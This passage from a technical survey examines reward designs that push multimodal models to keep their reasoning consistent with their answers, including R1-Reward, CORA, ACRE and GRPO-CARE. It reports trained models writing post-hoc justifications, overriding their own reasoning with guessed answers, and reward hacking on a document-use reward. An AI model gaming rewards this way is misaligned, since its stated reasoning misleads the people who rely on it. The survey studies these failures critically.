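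| Correct | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formulas give different rewards only when the answer is wrong but the reasoning matches it. Under a plain sum, a model that can't identify the better response can still raise its reward by producing reasoning that matches whichever one it picks. Zhang and colleagues rejected the plain sum because it could lead the model to favor consistency over correctness, though they report no training run that used it.

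*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the same weakness in a format reward. A model was rewarded for tidy formatting while failing the problems, and the guide recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct. R1-Reward still adds its format term separately. This probably does little harm, because most outputs should have the right format after the supervised stage, and a bonus that every output receives cancels out when rewards are normalized.

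Because the rewards are multiplied, a mismatch between reasoning and answer goes unpenalized when the answer is wrong, which is when a reader most needs the reasoning to show what went wrong. The incentive for consistency also weakens as questions get harder. For a model that is right 60% of the time, matching its reasoning to its answer adds an average of 0.3 to the reward, compared with 0.5 under a plain sum.

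The formula also affects how the model removes a mismatch. When the number is correct but the reasoning supports the other response, the reward is 1.5. Changing the number to match the reasoning would lower the reward to 0.5, while changing the reasoning to match the number would raise it to 2.0. When the reasoning is right and the number is wrong, changing the number to match the reasoning raises the reward from 0.5 to 2.0. The model therefore learns to change the less reliable part to match the more reliable one. If the number is more often right, the model might learn to compare the responses more carefully, or it might just learn to argue for a number it has already chosen, since both earn the same reward.

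A correct answer with mismatched reasoning doesn't necessarily get a negative advantage either. Reinforce++ normalizes over the batch, so the advantage is negative only if the batch's average reward exceeds 1.5. If 90% of correct answers have matching reasoning, the model has to be right more than 69% of the time to reach that average. Below that, training still reinforces the mismatched output, though less than a consistent one. If every answer in a batch is correct and fewer than 10% have mismatched reasoning, the advantages of the mismatched outputs fall below −3 and StableReinforce filters them out.

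Other systems have adopted the multiplied form. *Thyme* (2025), a model that writes code to crop and process images, uses the same formula after a supervised stage. *MIRA* (2026), which diagnoses from medical images, uses the same structure with adjustable weights and a consistency score anywhere between 0 and 1. It multiplies for the same reason, to avoid giving a large bonus to coherent reasoning that leads to a wrong diagnosis. CORA instead normalizes each reward separately.

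### What the results leave open

R1-Reward picked the preferred response 71.9% of the time on VL Reward-Bench, a test of multimodal reward models. The best earlier open model scored 65.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2%. On Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2%, about ten points above the previous best. On the third benchmark, from the same project as the MM-RLHF training data, it scored 80.6%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet (82.4%) and an earlier reward model (82.0%). It passed them only with a majority vote over several outputs. All the models it was compared with date from 2024 or early 2025.

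To see which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed some of them and tested on VL Reward-Bench again:

| Version, trained on the same 200,000 pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional reward model that gives scores without reasoning | 56.4% |
| SFT only | 64.8% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, without the limit on probability changes | 67.4% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning, without the filter on advantages | 69.0% |
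| Full method | 71.9% |

SFT alone brought the model roughly level with GPT-4o, which wrote its training examples and scored 65.8%. Reinforcement learning added another 7.1 points, putting the model ahead of GPT-4o. But that stage combined the correctness reward, the consistency reward and the changes to the algorithm. The preprint reports no score for a version without the consistency reward or for reinforcement learning without SFT, so the results can't separate the effect of the consistency reward from that of the supervised stage or the correctness reward. Zhang and colleagues write only that removing the consistency reward led to "significant hallucination behaviors" and made stable evaluation difficult.

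The experiments also don't test faithfulness, because they never alter the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes. After training, the model's outputs were about 15% shorter than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, but shorter outputs also leave less text that could contradict the answer.

*GRPO-CARE* (2026), a method for questions about video, comes closer to providing the missing comparison. It adds a consistency bonus to the accuracy reward, based on the probability that a slowly updated reference model assigns to the answer given the reasoning. It reports a 24.5% increase in reasoning consistency over standard GRPO and a 6.7% gain on the hardest level of its benchmark. But *GRPO-CARE* also drops the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference.

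### An AI-text detector with added rewards

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware AIGC Detection via Alignment and Reinforcement*, used the same two stages to train REVEAL, which reads a text and explains whether a human or an AI wrote it. The second stage uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a plain sum of three terms:

Reward = accuracy + format + consistency

The accuracy score is 1 or 0, and a format violation subtracts 1 point. For the consistency score, GPT-4o gives the reasoning three ratings between 0 and 1, for whether it supports the answer, whether it is coherent and grounded in the text, and how specific it is. If the consistency score is the average of these ratings, a wrong answer with a perfect consistency score receives 1 point, the same as a correct answer with a consistency score of 0. If it is their sum, the wrong answer can receive 3 points.

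GPT-4o itself was 52% accurate at the detection task on the paper's test set, which is close to chance. It can probably judge whether the reasoning supports the answer, but it may not be able to judge whether the clues in the reasoning are evidence of anything.

The supervised stage has a different weakness from R1-Reward's. OpenAI's o3 wrote the 24,000 example chains after seeing the correct label, and was told to reason as if it had not. Without the label, o3 was right on only 76% of the test texts. If the training texts were similar, o3 argued for a label it would not have chosen in about a quarter of the examples. Those chains are post-hoc justifications, even if they are consistent. The training loss also gives the answer more weight than a standard loss does, to keep long reasoning from distracting the model from its final label.

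Wang and colleagues give more evidence than Zhang and colleagues on what each stage contributes:

| Version | Accuracy on the paper's own test set | Average on other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 96.3% | 89.9% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Without reasoning before the answer | 91.0% | 85.2% |
| Without SFT | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from SFT. Without it, the model spent much of the early reinforcement learning on learning the output format, and its consistency scores stayed low. This supports a supervised start, at least for an 8-billion-parameter model on an unfamiliar task. Reinforcement learning added 0.1 points on the paper's own test set and 1.2 points elsewhere, but no version removes only the consistency score, so its contribution to these gains is unclear. Consistency scores rose during training, which is expected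 because the same judge provides the reward and the measurement.

The version without reasoning reached 91.0%, so most of the correct labels don't require a reasoning chain. An ordinary classifier that writes no reasoning reached 97.8% on the same test set, slightly above REVEAL, but its average across all the benchmarks was lower.

### A sum in which both terms have right answers

Adding rewards is less risky when each term has its own correct answer. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that checks search-engine answers sentence by sentence. They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the supporting documents, not consistency between reasoning and answer or faithfulness in the strict sense. In their example, a document states that the novel *1984* was published in 1949. An answer saying that George Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to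 agree with the document but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948.

For each sentence, the model first judges whether the documents support it, then reasons about whether it is true, and finally gives a verdict. Human annotators labelled both judgments. After SFT on these examples, the model trained with GRPO and this reward for each sentence:

r = c + 0.5 × f

Here c is the score for the verdict on truth, and f is the score for the judgment about the documents. A sentence with the wrong final verdict can still earn f, but apparently only if the model judged the documents correctly. The partial credit therefore rewards a correct intermediate step, whereas a consistency judge would reward any coherent argument.

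Ma and colleagues did test the reward terms separately. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone made the model worse than SFT at both finding incorrect sentences and picking out the worst answer to a query. Adding f let it beat SFT only at the second. The model beat SFT at both once it also received a reward for spotting errors, which are rare in the data (87% of sentences are correct). The gains were still small. The F1 for incorrect sentences rose from 33.8% to 34.5%, and detection of the worst answer rose from 36.4% to 36.9%, or about one query in a test set of 214. They suspect that the task has few new lines of reasoning for reinforcement learning to discover.

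### Other ways to join the two kinds of training

All of these systems finish SFT before reinforcement learning begins, which *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) calls the prevailing approach. More recent systems still use it, including *AffToM* (2026), which concerns emotions in videos of group interactions. *AffToM* uses a format reward to preserve the structure the model learned during SFT, and a judge to check the reasoning and answer against the video.

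SFT can also teach habits that a consistency reward won't remove. Some of the supervised examples for *Thyme* contained a badly cropped image followed by a correction, to teach the model to recover from mistakes. The model instead learned to make a poor first attempt and then fix it. A detector that exempts self-correction would have accepted this pattern. The developers solved the problem by training only on the last round of each example.

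A second option is to alternate SFT and reinforcement learning, using the model's own best outputs as new examples in each later round of SFT. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, with two rounds of each. A contradiction detector can supply part of the reward and also select the examples for the next round of SFT. VeriCoT uses a logic solver to select reasoning chains for SFT.

The third option is to train on both signals at once, with a single weighted loss:

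L = (1 − μ) × L(RL) + μ × L(SFT)

L(SFT) is high when the model assigns low probability to the example chains, and L(RL) is the usual GRPO loss. The weight μ ranges from 0 (pure reinforcement learning) to 1 (pure imitation). *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) gradually lowers μ during training and reports clearly better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In a preliminary experiment, *SRFT* (2025) added the two losses, and the model learned more efficiently than with the two-stage sequence. One explanation in the paper is that example chains from other models are not always the best solutions, so a full stage of imitation can steer the model in a worse direction. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a version without a separate weight. It averages the loss over all tokens, so the balance depends on how many come from examples and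 how many from rollouts.

Researchers disagree about whether the two losses work against each other. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives both from the single objective of succeeding as often as possible while staying close to a set of demonstrations, and concludes that they don't intrinsically conflict. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* shows that combining them can lower the reward. Both claims can be true, because a model that optimizes the combined objective may give up some reward to stay close to the demonstrations. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) adds that SFT updates are biased and reinforcement-learning updates are noisy, and that reweighting the losses fixes neither problem.

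A literature search found no single-loss method that includes an inconsistency term, though one may exist. Adding the term would be simple because it would change only the reward used in L(RL). But L(SFT) trains the model to imitate every sentence of an example chain, including any contradiction. In two-stage training, this imitation ends before the consistency reward begins. With a single loss, the model could learn contradictions from the examples while losing reward for similar ones in its own rollouts. The examples would therefore need more careful screening than GPT-4o's chains got in R1-Reward.

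## A trained classifier as the consistency reward: CORA

Unlike *R1-Reward*, *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reasoning and answer disagree before designing a reward to discourage such disagreement. It used outcome-only GRPO with a format reward to train four open Qwen vision-language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of task: spatial questions about images, mathematics problems with figures, and puzzles that ask for the missing part of a visual pattern.

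For each run, they had checkpoints from early, midway and late in training answer the training questions. This produced about 719,000 usable outputs. GPT-5 extracted the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer from each output and compared them. An output counted as inconsistent if the two differed or if either was missing, so the rates combine real contradictions with reasoning that never reaches a conclusion.

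### Inconsistency under outcome-only training

Inconsistency was widespread across models and tasks, persisted throughout training, and often grew. It was less common on spatial questions, where a model can often read the answer off the image, than on mathematics and puzzles. In inconsistent outputs, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. For example, when asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, the model reasoned that the trailer was closer because it looked larger, then correctly answered "traffic cone".

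An outcome-only reward encourages this, because the model earns the full reward if it ignores its reasoning and answers "traffic cone", but earns nothing for its answer if it follows its reasoning. A model that can often guess the answer from the image may therefore learn to override bad reasoning instead of correcting it. Cao and colleagues likewise suggest that the models learn shortcuts to the right answer.

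Supervised training before reinforcement learning does not prevent reasoning that contradicts the answer. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 example reasoning chains for spatial questions before applying outcome-only GRPO. The final model's reasoning still contradicted its answer in 26.1% of outputs. Its accuracy was 65.2%, one percentage point above the original model's.

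But outcome-only training may not always reduce consistency. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on answers alone was about 2 points more consistent than the untrained model. SFT on reasoning chains added another 7 points. However, a teacher model had written those chains to fit the correct labels, so their consistency was almost guaranteed, and some were probably post-hoc justifications like those in REVEAL's training data.

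### Training the detector

R1-Reward uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge its rollouts. In CORA, Cao and colleagues replaced this judge with a classifier that takes less compute to run on every rollout. They trained the classifier with supervised learning. They trained the Qwen models with reinforcement learning directly from the public instruction-tuned versions, without SFT on example chains.

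The classifier treats consistency as an NLI problem. The premise is the question together with the whole reasoning chain, and the hypothesis is a sentence of the form "The final answer is: B". If the premise entails the hypothesis, the output counts as consistent. Because the classifier processes the chain in one pass, it avoids the false alarms of pairwise checks. Like answer matching, though, it isn't designed to catch contradictions between steps.

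To train it, Cao and colleagues drew about 90,000 examples from the outputs that GPT-5 had labelled, spread across tasks, labels and stages of training. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a text-classification model, on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Consistent outputs recognized | Inconsistent outputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
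| Spatial questions | 89.2% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 81.0% | 86.1% | 75.7% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-5. If 10% of rollouts were inconsistent, about 79% of the puzzle rollouts flagged by the classifier would actually be inconsistent, but only 38% of the flagged mathematics rollouts would be. The classifier was trained on outputs from models trained without a consistency reward, and it stays frozen during CORA's training, so it may encounter kinds of reasoning that were absent from its training data.

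The reward is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the classifier assigns to "consistent".

### Normalizing the two rewards separately

Standard GRPO would add this probability to the task reward (correctness and format) and normalize the sum. Cao and colleagues worried that whichever reward varied more within a group would drown out the other. CORA therefore computes an advantage for each reward and combines the two afterwards:

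A = α × A(task) + β × A(consistency)

Suppose a group has four rollouts, two correct and two wrong, and one of each pair is consistent. The methods then give these advantages:

| Rollout | Task reward | Consistency score | Rewards summed first | Separate, equal weights | Separate, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, consistent | 1 | 0.9 | +1.39 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Correct, inconsistent | 1 | 0.2 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
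| Wrong, consistent | 0 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, inconsistent | 0 | 0.2 | −1.39 | −2 | −1.5 |

If the two rewards are normalized separately and weighted equally, a wrong answer with matching reasoning scores the same as a correct answer whose reasoning doesn't match. Summing the rewards before normalizing keeps the correct answer ahead. Separate normalization therefore needs a smaller weight on consistency. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cao and colleagues kept the accuracy weight α at 1, with the consistency weight β at 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions.

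The benefit of separate normalization is clearest on easy questions. If all four rollouts are correct but one is inconsistent, summing the rewards before normalizing gives that rollout an advantage of −1.73 for any consistency weight β. Normalizing them separately gives it −0.87 at β = 0.5 and −0.09 at β = 0.05, which keeps the consistency reward from dominating the update.

However, dividing the consistency scores by their own standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four scores in the table were 0.91, 0.89, 0.91 and 0.89, the separate advantages would not change, although a gap of 0.02 is probably noise in the classifier. Summing the rewards before normalizing would make that gap almost irrelevant in a group with both right and wrong answers.

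The same division seems to undo part of CORA's training schedule. Cao and colleagues multiply the consistency score by a factor that changes during training. For spatial questions, the factor is zero for the first 200 steps, then jumps to 0.3 and halves every 40 steps. The reward ends when the factor falls below 0.05. Because the whole group shares this factor, it cancels when the scores are normalized. If the code follows the published formulas, the gradual decay has almost no effect, and the schedule only switches the reward on for about 100 steps.

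*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed separate normalization for training with several rewards a few months before *CORA*. It starts with an example of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, where the first rollout fails both. GRPO gives the second rollout the same advantage whether it passes one or both. With separate normalization, the second rollout's advantage is twice as large if it passes both as if it passes one. The experiments covered tool use, length limits, and bugs in code, but not consistency.

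Liu, Dong and colleagues also found that weighting rewards often fails to prioritize them. If one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model may optimize the easier one even when it has the lower weight. This could well apply to consistency rewards, since matching an answer to some reasoning is probably easier than solving the problem. They therefore give the easier reward only when the rollout has earned the harder one. In the example above, the wrong but consistent rollout's score of 0.9 would become 0. With equal weights, the four advantages would then be +2.69, +0.80, −1.74 and −1.74, putting both correct answers clearly ahead.

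Kancheti and colleagues combine both ideas for consistency. They normalize each reward separately and, like R1-Reward, count consistency only for correct answers. They also let the weight adjust itself. After each batch, the weight λ changes according to

λ ← λ + η × (target − average consistency)

where η sets the speed of adjustment, and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The weight grows while the model misses the target and shrinks once the model exceeds it. With this method and two further rewards for describing the image accurately, inconsistency fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, and accuracy rose slightly above that of ordinary GRPO. Simply adding the extra rewards reduced inconsistency but cost accuracy, and a multiplied version did worse on both. That result counts somewhat against R1-Reward's formula, though the image rewards make the comparison indirect.

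### Gains and failures

CORA lowered the inconsistency rate in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark and raised accuracy in 15. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including those for a version that sums the rewards before normalizing. Each cell gives accuracy, then the inconsistency rate.

| Benchmark | Outcome-only | CORA | Rewards summed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.75% / 8.08% | 78.24% / 7.36% | 76.12% / 1.22% |
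| MathVision | 12.99% / 15.80% | 17.00% / 8.28% | 14.08% / 10.60% |
| MathVista | 67.90% / 9.89% | 69.30% / 6.48% | 68.10% / 0.50% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.10% / 16.29% | 76.60% / 3.37% | 75.30% / 0.55% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.28% / 12.54% | 31.83% / 2.50% | 30.78% / 3.27% |

Inconsistency fell most on the two puzzle benchmarks, where the classifier is most accurate. It barely fell on CVBench, which is unsurprising because the consistency reward had a tiny weight and was applied only briefly. Most accuracy gains were about a point or less. MathVision's gain was larger, but its baseline is suspiciously weak. The outcome-only model with 7 billion parameters scored 12.99%, well below the 19.01% of the 3-billion-parameter version, and CORA did not close the gap.

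The failures are concentrated in the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B. On MathVision, its inconsistency rate rose from 46.96% to 54.78%, and its accuracy fell from 15.36% to 11.71%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a consistency reward helps only if the model can already write meaningful reasoning, and that small models often write incomplete or empty chains. The model's inconsistency rate on PuzzleVQA fits this explanation, since it was 100% before CORA and 99.90% after. But its accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51.10% to 63.35%, the largest gain in the study. More consistent reasoning can't explain that gain, because the inconsistency rate hardly changed.

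Summing the rewards produced the most consistent model on three of the five benchmarks, but it was less accurate than CORA on all five and less accurate than outcome-only training on three. Cao and colleagues attribute this to late training, when most answers in a group are equally right or wrong, so differences in consistency dominate the update. This is plausible, but removing separate normalization also removes the low values of β, so the summed version gives consistency much more weight. A separately normalized run with a larger β would show how much of the difference comes from the added weight alone.

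In another test, GPT-4o-mini replaced the classifier as the source of the reward for spatial questions. Inconsistency on CVBench fell further, to 5.95%, but accuracy dropped to 75.32%, below the outcome-only model. Outputs were consistent but wrong 22.14% of the time, compared with 18.95% for CORA. Cao and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge may influence its scores. This is the second case in which the more consistent model was less accurate.

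### Did the answers change, or the reasoning?

Cao and colleagues split the outputs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by correctness and consistency. On PuzzleVQA, the share of outputs with a correct answer but inconsistent reasoning fell by about 10 points, and the share with a correct answer and consistent reasoning rose by 11, so overall accuracy barely changed. The model more often wrote reasoning that matched its correct answers, rather than changing its answers to follow its earlier reasoning, which would have made more of them wrong.

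Judging by the paper's sample outputs, some of this new reasoning could be post-hoc justification. After CORA, the model again answered that the traffic cone was closer. Its new reasoning says that the cone looks smaller than the trailer, then that the cone's size and position suggest it is closer. This conclusion now matches the answer, but looking smaller is not evidence of being closer. In a geometry problem, the new reasoning describes two angles as "corresponding", which would make them equal, but then infers that they add up to 180°. It reaches the correct answer of 130°, so the classifier is unlikely to flag it. The paper presents both outputs as improvements and describes CORA's reasoning as more faithful, but it reports no test of whether altering the reasoning changes the answer.

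On MathVision, most of the newly consistent outputs were wrong. Consistent and correct outputs rose from 9.08% to 15.46%, while consistent but wrong ones rose from 30.20% to 53.75%. These figures imply that 60.72% of the baseline's outputs were inconsistent, but the main results give 15.80%. One possible reason is that the split includes unfinished outputs, since responses to mathematics problems were limited to 512 tokens. Inconsistency fell by about half in both sets of figures.

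### When the judge also supplies the training labels

GPT-5 labelled the training data for CORA's classifier and also measured the inconsistency of the finished models. If GPT-5 tends to accept some kind of mismatch, the classifier learns to accept it, training can reward it, and the final measurement counts it as consistent. The reported rates therefore show how well the models meet GPT-5's standard and are not an independent check on the reward.

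The large drops are probably still real, because comparing a stated conclusion with an answer is an easy task for a strong model. But the paper reports no human check of GPT-5's labels and no second judge, so small differences are weak evidence. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, because they are measured against reference answers.

A similar overlap appears in an earlier text-only experiment. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer from retrieved documents, cite them, and refuse when the documents contain no answer. Sometimes a model found the answer in its reasoning and then refused to give it. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model settled on Josef Bican (805 goals), with two sources, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer.

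Sim and colleagues added an NLI model's score to the reward, measuring whether the reasoning entails the decision to answer or refuse. Across two models and three datasets, consistency rose by 8% on average. A combined score for correct answers, citations and refusals fell in five of the six cases, by 1.2% on average. They used NLI for both the reward and the measure of consistency, so the gain in consistency is less certain than the drop in the combined score. SFT followed by GRPO beat the reverse order by about 15%, which is some evidence for starting with supervised training. That comparison used ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models.

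### Amazon's search agents

*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, applied consistency rewards to search agents, which alternate between reasoning, searching and reading documents. An NLI model worked poorly for comparing the last piece of reasoning with the answer, because the answers were often only a name or a short phrase and the model tended to find no entailment even when the reasoning supported them. The study instead checked whether the text of the answer appears in the reasoning, a test that the agent can pass just by writing the answer there. CORA's full-sentence hypothesis and task-specific training may help with the problem of short answers.

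Their reward adds two small terms to a reward for an exactly correct answer:

R = correct answer + 0.05 × use of documents + 0.02 × reasoning-answer consistency

A 14-billion-parameter reward model classifies whether the reasoning takes the retrieved documents into account. It was trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its classifications matched those of one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples.

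| Rewards used, average over seven benchmarks | Correct answers | Use of documents | Reasoning-answer consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Correct answer and use of documents | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| All three terms in the formula | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The reward for using documents raised reasoning-answer consistency almost as much on its own as it did combined with the direct reward for consistency, so the direct reward added almost nothing. The format reward had a far larger effect, but it lowered consistency, while accuracy hardly changed. The model trained with the format reward often kept searching until it ran out of turns, then had to answer without having reasoned to a conclusion.

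The extra terms start only after the first pass through the training data, then grow to full strength over the next half pass. When Xu and colleagues applied the document reward from the first step, use of documents reached 76.6%, but accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 44.7% for the delayed version. They call this reward hacking. Outcome-only training also achieved about 43.3%, so the early reward seems to have cancelled the gain in accuracy without lowering it further. Weights above 0.05 also reduced performance.

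Xu and colleagues argue that their evaluation is not circular, because a newer Claude model served as the judge. That argument applies only to the existing search agents they examined first. For the agents they trained, the reward model supplied both the reward and the score for using documents. The gain in accuracy is firmer evidence than that score, because three runs with the document reward reached between 44.2% and 44.6% accuracy, all above the outcome-only agent.

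## Shuffled options and ranked rollouts: ACRE and the groupwise ranking reward

R1-Reward and CORA use a detector to check the model's finished output. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead change the question and check whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Shuffling the options

Their method, ACRE, works on multiple-choice questions about images and videos. It has four steps:

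1. The model sees the image or video, the question and the options, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program shuffles the options.
3. The model sees the same image or video, the shuffled question and its own original reasoning, and gives a second answer.
4. A program compares the two answers with each other and with the correct one, by content and not by letter.

The second answer takes little extra compute because the model writes no new reasoning. In one comparison, it increased training from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

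Suppose a video shows someone cracking eggs into a bowl, and the question is what they will pick up next: (A) a knife, (B) a plate, (C) a whisk or (D) a spoon. The model reasons that the person will need the whisk to beat the eggs, and answers "C". After the shuffle, the whisk is option A. If the model relies on the word "whisk" in its reasoning, it now answers "A", so its two answers agree. A model biased toward option C answers "C" again, which is now a different object. Both models wrote the same reasoning and first answer, so a detector that only reads that text would give them the same reward.

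Huang and colleagues started ACRE from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the developers of Video-R1, an earlier video-reasoning model, had trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 165,000 example chains. They then ran GRPO on 9,200 questions, adding a consistency reward to the usual rewards for format and a correct first answer. The last column of the table assumes 1 point for a correct first answer and leaves out the format reward and a small length bonus.

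| First answer | Second answer | Consistency reward | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 2 |
| One correct, one wrong | (either order) | 0.9 | 1.9 if the first is correct, 0.9 if not |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer that changes after the shuffle loses only 0.1 points out of 2. This hardly matters in most groups, but if all the first answers are correct, the penalty can determine the whole update.

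The 0.9 matters more when the first answer is wrong and the second is right. In that case, the reasoning may have been sound and only the final letter wrong. This was the more common failure in Video-R1's outputs on MMVU, a set of video questions that require expert knowledge. Of those outputs, 18.4% combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined flawed reasoning with a correct answer. Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their models, whose answers were right more often than the conclusions of their reasoning. The tasks differed, and Video-R1 started with supervised training while their models did not, so either difference could explain the conflict.

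If all the first answers in a group are wrong, rewarding these rollouts reinforces the wrong letter along with the reasoning that led to the right second answer.

The 0.3 reward for repeating a wrong answer is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues suggest that it stabilizes training by encouraging coherent reasoning. Accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with 0.3, 64.3% without the reward and 62.9% with 0.5.

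### What a stable answer shows

Huang and colleagues measure consistency in two ways. The reasoning-answer consistency rate is the share of outputs whose answer agrees with the reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The option-shuffling consistency rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the same option before and after the shuffle, with its reasoning held fixed.

| Measure | After SFT | SFT, then plain GRPO | SFT, then ACRE |
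| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning-answer consistency, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning-answer consistency, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Option-shuffling consistency, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Option-shuffling consistency, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Option-shuffling consistency, TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Average accuracy, three video benchmarks | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
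| Average accuracy, two mathematics benchmarks | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

Plain GRPO lowered the first measure and raised the second, so the two measure different things. Human experts also checked 50 outputs per model on MathVista and on MMVU, and found a pattern similar to GPT-4o-mini's. But the gap between plain GRPO and ACRE was only four outputs on MathVista and two on MMVU.

The shuffling rates are surprisingly low. The rate on TempCompass after SFT was 5.9%, whereas picking the second answer at random from four options would match the first 25% of the time. Huang and colleagues explain that supervised chains often end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". If the model copies that letter after the shuffle, it usually selects a different option. A low rate may therefore mean that the model followed the last line too literally, rather than that it ignored its reasoning. ACRE could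 raise the rate simply by training the model to write "the whisk" instead of "C", without improving the argument.

A high rate doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning either. When the model gives its second answer, it still sees the video and the question. It could recognize from these both times that a whisk comes next, and so give stable answers without using its reasoning. Ruling this out would require altering or truncating the reasoning. Huang and colleagues show, for one question, that the model attended more to the options and the reasoning when giving its final answer after ACRE than after plain GRPO, but attention on a single question is weak evidence of dependence.

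The accuracy gains should also be discounted somewhat. ACRE gained 4.8 points over plain GRPO on MMVU, but only 1.5 on TempCompass and 0.3 on VideoMME, so most of the average gain on video came from MMVU. Huang and colleagues reported results for six combinations of reward values on MMVU, and the main results use the best one. Even the worst beat plain GRPO by about 2 points, so the choice of values probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In a separate run that used only video questions in the reinforcement-learning stage, ACRE beat plain GRPO on two benchmarks without videos, by 1.5 points on MathVista and 1.2 on MathVerse.

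### Other changes to the input

*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to testing the reasoning itself. The method cuts a reasoning chain partway through, adds slight noise to the image, has the model finish the chain several times, and rewards agreement among the answers. The same opening often led to different options, which suggests that the first part of the reasoning hadn't determined the answer. But even when the continuations agree, the model may have taken the answer from the image rather than from the reasoning.

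Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, rotate the image in cases where this doesn't affect the correct answer. Half of a GRPO group's rollouts come from the original image and half from the rotated one, and a program pairs them up. Both rollouts in a pair earn a bonus only if both are correct. Unlike ACRE, this gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer, because Zou and colleagues regard such repetition as a shortcut that the reward should rule out. Since two correct answers necessarily agree, the bonus in effect rewards answering correctly on both images.

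The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on mathematics and logic to 52.8%, from 50.6% with plain GRPO. Because the model writes new reasoning for the rotated image, this result concerns whether its answers are stable, not whether they follow from a particular chain of reasoning.

### A reference model in place of a second answer

*GRPO-CARE* also feeds the reasoning back into a model, but measures the probability of the existing answer instead of collecting a second one. For each rollout with a correct answer, a reference model processes the video, the question and the reasoning. The method averages the probabilities this model assigns to the answer's tokens and caps the result at 0.95. The rollout earns a bonus of 0.5 if this value is no more than 0.01 below the group's average. The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training, and every ten steps its weights move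 0.5% of the way towards the trained model's weights. Training did not begin with a supervised stage.

Unlike ACRE's comparison, comparing each rollout with its group's average removes much of what the reference model could have answered without the reasoning, because all the rollouts in a group share the same video and question. But a chain can still make an answer more likely just by stating it at the end, even if the earlier steps don't support it.

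With GPT-4.1 as the judge, reasoning-answer consistency rose from 57.9% under plain GRPO to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest level of the paper's benchmark rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. The method also drops GRPO's penalty for drift, which gave 70.0% consistency and 51.3% accuracy without the bonus. So the bonus accounts for only about half of the gain in consistency and a third of the gain in accuracy.

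In another version, the reference model wrote its own answer from the reasoning, and the rollout earned the bonus if that answer was correct. This version had the highest consistency, 86.4%, but only 49.4% accuracy on the hardest level. As in CORA's experiments, the most consistent model was not the most accurate.

### Ranking correct rollouts against each other

Shuffling requires multiple-choice questions, a restriction that Cao and colleagues criticize in earlier methods. The groupwise ranking reward in *Prioritizing the Best* needs only an answer that a program can check. Its developers, at the University of Notre Dame, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on questions about images without adding a supervised stage.

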